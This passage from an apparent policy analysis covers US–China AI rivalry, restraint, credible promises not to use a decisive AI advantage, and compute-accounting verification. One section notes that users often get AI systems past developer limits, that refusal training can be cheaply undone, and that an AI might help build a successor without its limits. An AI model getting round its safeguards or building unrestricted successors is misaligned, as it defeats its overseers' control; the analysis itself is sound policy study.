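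*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win it or slow it down.

The two approaches imply opposite policies on protecting data centres. Wohlstetter's case for protection does not settle the question, because he wanted to protect weapons meant for retaliation, while a data centre might be producing what the rival fears. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to disarm it would be alarmed if the project became harder to stop.

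Mazarr thinks governments are unlikely to face that choice, because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. AI may surpass people in one field years before another, and its discoveries will still need testing and manufacturing. If so, nobody will cross a sudden threshold that gives them control over everyone else. The strategy depends heavily on this forecast being right and on leaders sharing it.

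Analysts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments do not know who is ahead, so a quick and open race could be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks haste is dangerous because companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as quick, but companies rushing to beat each other have little reason to be open.

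Some proposals described as "restraint" would not restrain AI. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use the word for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad. They argue that Chinese progress in AI is not an existential threat to the United States, which has nuclear weapons to protect it. They favour investment at home, lighter regulation of AI companies and less punitive trade policy. Their view might still reduce the danger of war, since a government that does not fear its rival's AI has less reason to attack it.

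According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Katzke and Futerman propose that states refrain entirely from developing superintelligence. Whether states could agree to this depends partly on what they expect to gain by building it alone. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a first strike to this model makes the rivalry worse.

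The danger of losing control of the system could change this result. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and suppose that whenever anyone builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves each side with −20 instead of its usual payoff:

| | Both refrain | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger of catastrophe | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
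| 10% chance of catastrophe | 3 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.1 |

The danger turns the race into a stag hunt, a game in which each state does best if both refrain. A state should refrain if it is more than about 64% sure that its rival will too. The two governments can agree to refrain only if both believe in the danger and each can check what the other is doing.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest ask how the United States, if it did not hold back from building the most powerful AI, could convince rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries, even if its AI made this easy. They call this restraint too, but it is closer to promising not to use a weapon than to deciding not to build one. They say that a decisive advantage may be impossible and that their aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

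Any such promise faces two difficulties:

- The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold after AI has transformed the balance of power. A fine that looks enormous now might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.
- The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

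States often try to make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest use a standard division of these costs into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The money spent on mobilising troops |
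| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base built to defend an ally |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by behaving as promised | Assets held by a third party |

A sunk cost shows that a state is sincere only if an insincere state would not pay it, and Patell and Guest show that this condition fails here. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 30, and that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees the United States make some costly gesture. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would also get to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore copy any gesture that a restrained one was willing to make. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

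Tying hands works differently because the state is penalised only if it breaks its word. If the penalty were 110, even the aggressive government would keep its promise, since domination is worth only 100. The rival would be safe without finding out which kind of government it faced. But it is hard to make the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit them, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish a country that dominated them.

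Reducible costs do not depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. But this would deter the United States only if it valued the chips more than domination, and it might be able to take them back by force.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

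These calculations assume the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. It might instead doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate others. Patell and Guest argue that a modest promise could then be enough.

Suppose China would attack if it saw more than a 30% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against China. China puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 80%, the chance that the United States would then get it at 70%, and the chance that the United States would then use it at 70%. The overall chance is 39%, so China attacks. If American promises lowered China's estimate of the chance of use to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 28% and China would wait. If China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United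 States would get it, the promises would have to lower that estimate to 30% or less.

The same arithmetic suggests that a promise that reassured China one year might not be enough the next, because China would become surer of the first two points as American AI improved. However, China might only need to trust the promise until its own AI caught up.

Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust such assurances at all, and say Russia would take no comfort from them. Reagan's offer to share missile defences is a discouraging precedent because it did not satisfy Gorbachev. But a promise can make war less likely without removing all doubt.

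### Making domination impossible

In a firmer approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, the United States would act now to make it very difficult or impossible for itself to dominate others later. For example, it could ensure that its AI systems were unable to design decisive weapons or would refuse to.

Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse to design weapons. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Even a system that did refuse might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Engineers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but a mistake might be very hard to correct.

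Patell and Guest also list measures the United States could start on soon, though they consider none sufficient by itself. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop placing weapons that AI has helped to design in its most secretive category of programme, which only a handful of members of Congress hear about. Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Such a law would have to cover short operations, because a 2014 bill applied only to combat operations lasting more than a week, and an attack with AI-designed weapons might be over much sooner.

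Some of these steps could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest to China that the United States was about to have some.

Patell and Guest's most speculative ideas would build the limits into machines. An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only after an enemy attacked. Another mechanism would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. As with automated nuclear retaliation, one danger is that an enemy or a faulty sensor might set it off. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything of the kind today.

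### How AI differs from missile defence

The ABM Treaty limited a technology that was unusually easy to limit. The most powerful AI compares badly with it in most respects:

| | Missile defence in 1972 | The most powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see | Large radars and launchers, years before they are ready | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
| What rivals can count | Sites, launchers, interceptors and radars | Chips and computing power, but not capability |
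| Civilian value | Almost none | Very large |
| Who builds it | Contractors paid by the government | Mainly private companies, with their own money |

The last two differences may matter most. When Congress wanted to stop Safeguard, it could refuse to pay for it, and few people outside the defence industry lost anything. CSIS puts AI investment in 2025 at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, and cites an estimate that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Congress cannot stop this investment by withholding money, so it would have to pass a law against something that many voters and investors want.

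Private ownership of AI companies also makes a state's intentions harder to judge. The American government could promise not to seek superintelligence while American companies kept working on it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program made by a Google company, as evidence of American state power.

### Checking a limit on AI

Computing power is the most promising thing to measure. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second. Brundage describes a system of "compute accounting", in which a country shows what it has used its chips for, and inspectors try to keep the amount of computing use left unexplained small.

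Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97% of their use, leaving the equivalent of 30,000 chips unaccounted for. If a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips three months to train, a secret project could train it in ten months. If researchers then cut the computation needed to a third, the project would need just over three months. A limit on computing would therefore have to tighten as methods improved, unlike the fixed limit on radars in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

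According to Patell and Guest, who draw on Baker and colleagues (2025), a rival would have to be confident both that the AI systems it knows about lack the forbidden abilities and that there are no others. The first is hard to establish partly because anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so inspectors would have to keep checking. The second could require tracking chips across a whole country to rule out secret data centres. Harack and colleagues (2025) also stress how hard it is to prove that something does not exist. Both kinds of inspection would face the transparency–security trade-off, because they could reveal how to build better AI.

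These problems make a ban on certain abilities much harder to check than a limit on very large training projects. Brundage accepts that nobody could monitor the many smaller AI systems, but thinks monitoring the most advanced ones is possible. Chip makers could enforce the rules by selling new chips only to countries that complied, or by making chips that can be switched off remotely. This would work best against a country that depended on foreign chips, and would do little to hold the United States to its promises.

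Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower aim in the same collection, which is to make military AI recognisable. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that could, for example, require military AI to run on distinct hardware or carry a digital mark. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of profitable markets. Being able to recognise military AI could make it easier to limit particular military uses, but it would not limit how capable AI became. A government that wanted to cheat could also leave the mark off.

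### What the two governments are doing

Neither government has adopted a limit of this kind. The Trump administration predicted in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". It has loosened regulation and sought private money to build data centres on Army bases. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. American restrictions on chip exports are intended to slow China down and keep a lead, so they are not an example of restraint.

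Congress has shown some interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Its defence bill for the 2026 fiscal year provided for a Pentagon committee on the technology, whose duties would cover safeguards against misuse and plans for adopting AGI. Patell and Guest see this as an opportunity for the United States to promise not to use such systems for a first strike, but the bill did not require such a promise.

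According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing does not expect to fall suddenly and disastrously behind. Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model, and freely available Chinese models could win influence abroad. Leaders who think this way have little reason to attack American data centres or to give up much for a treaty. The dialogue on AI that China and the United States announced in September 2026 does not commit either government to slowing down.
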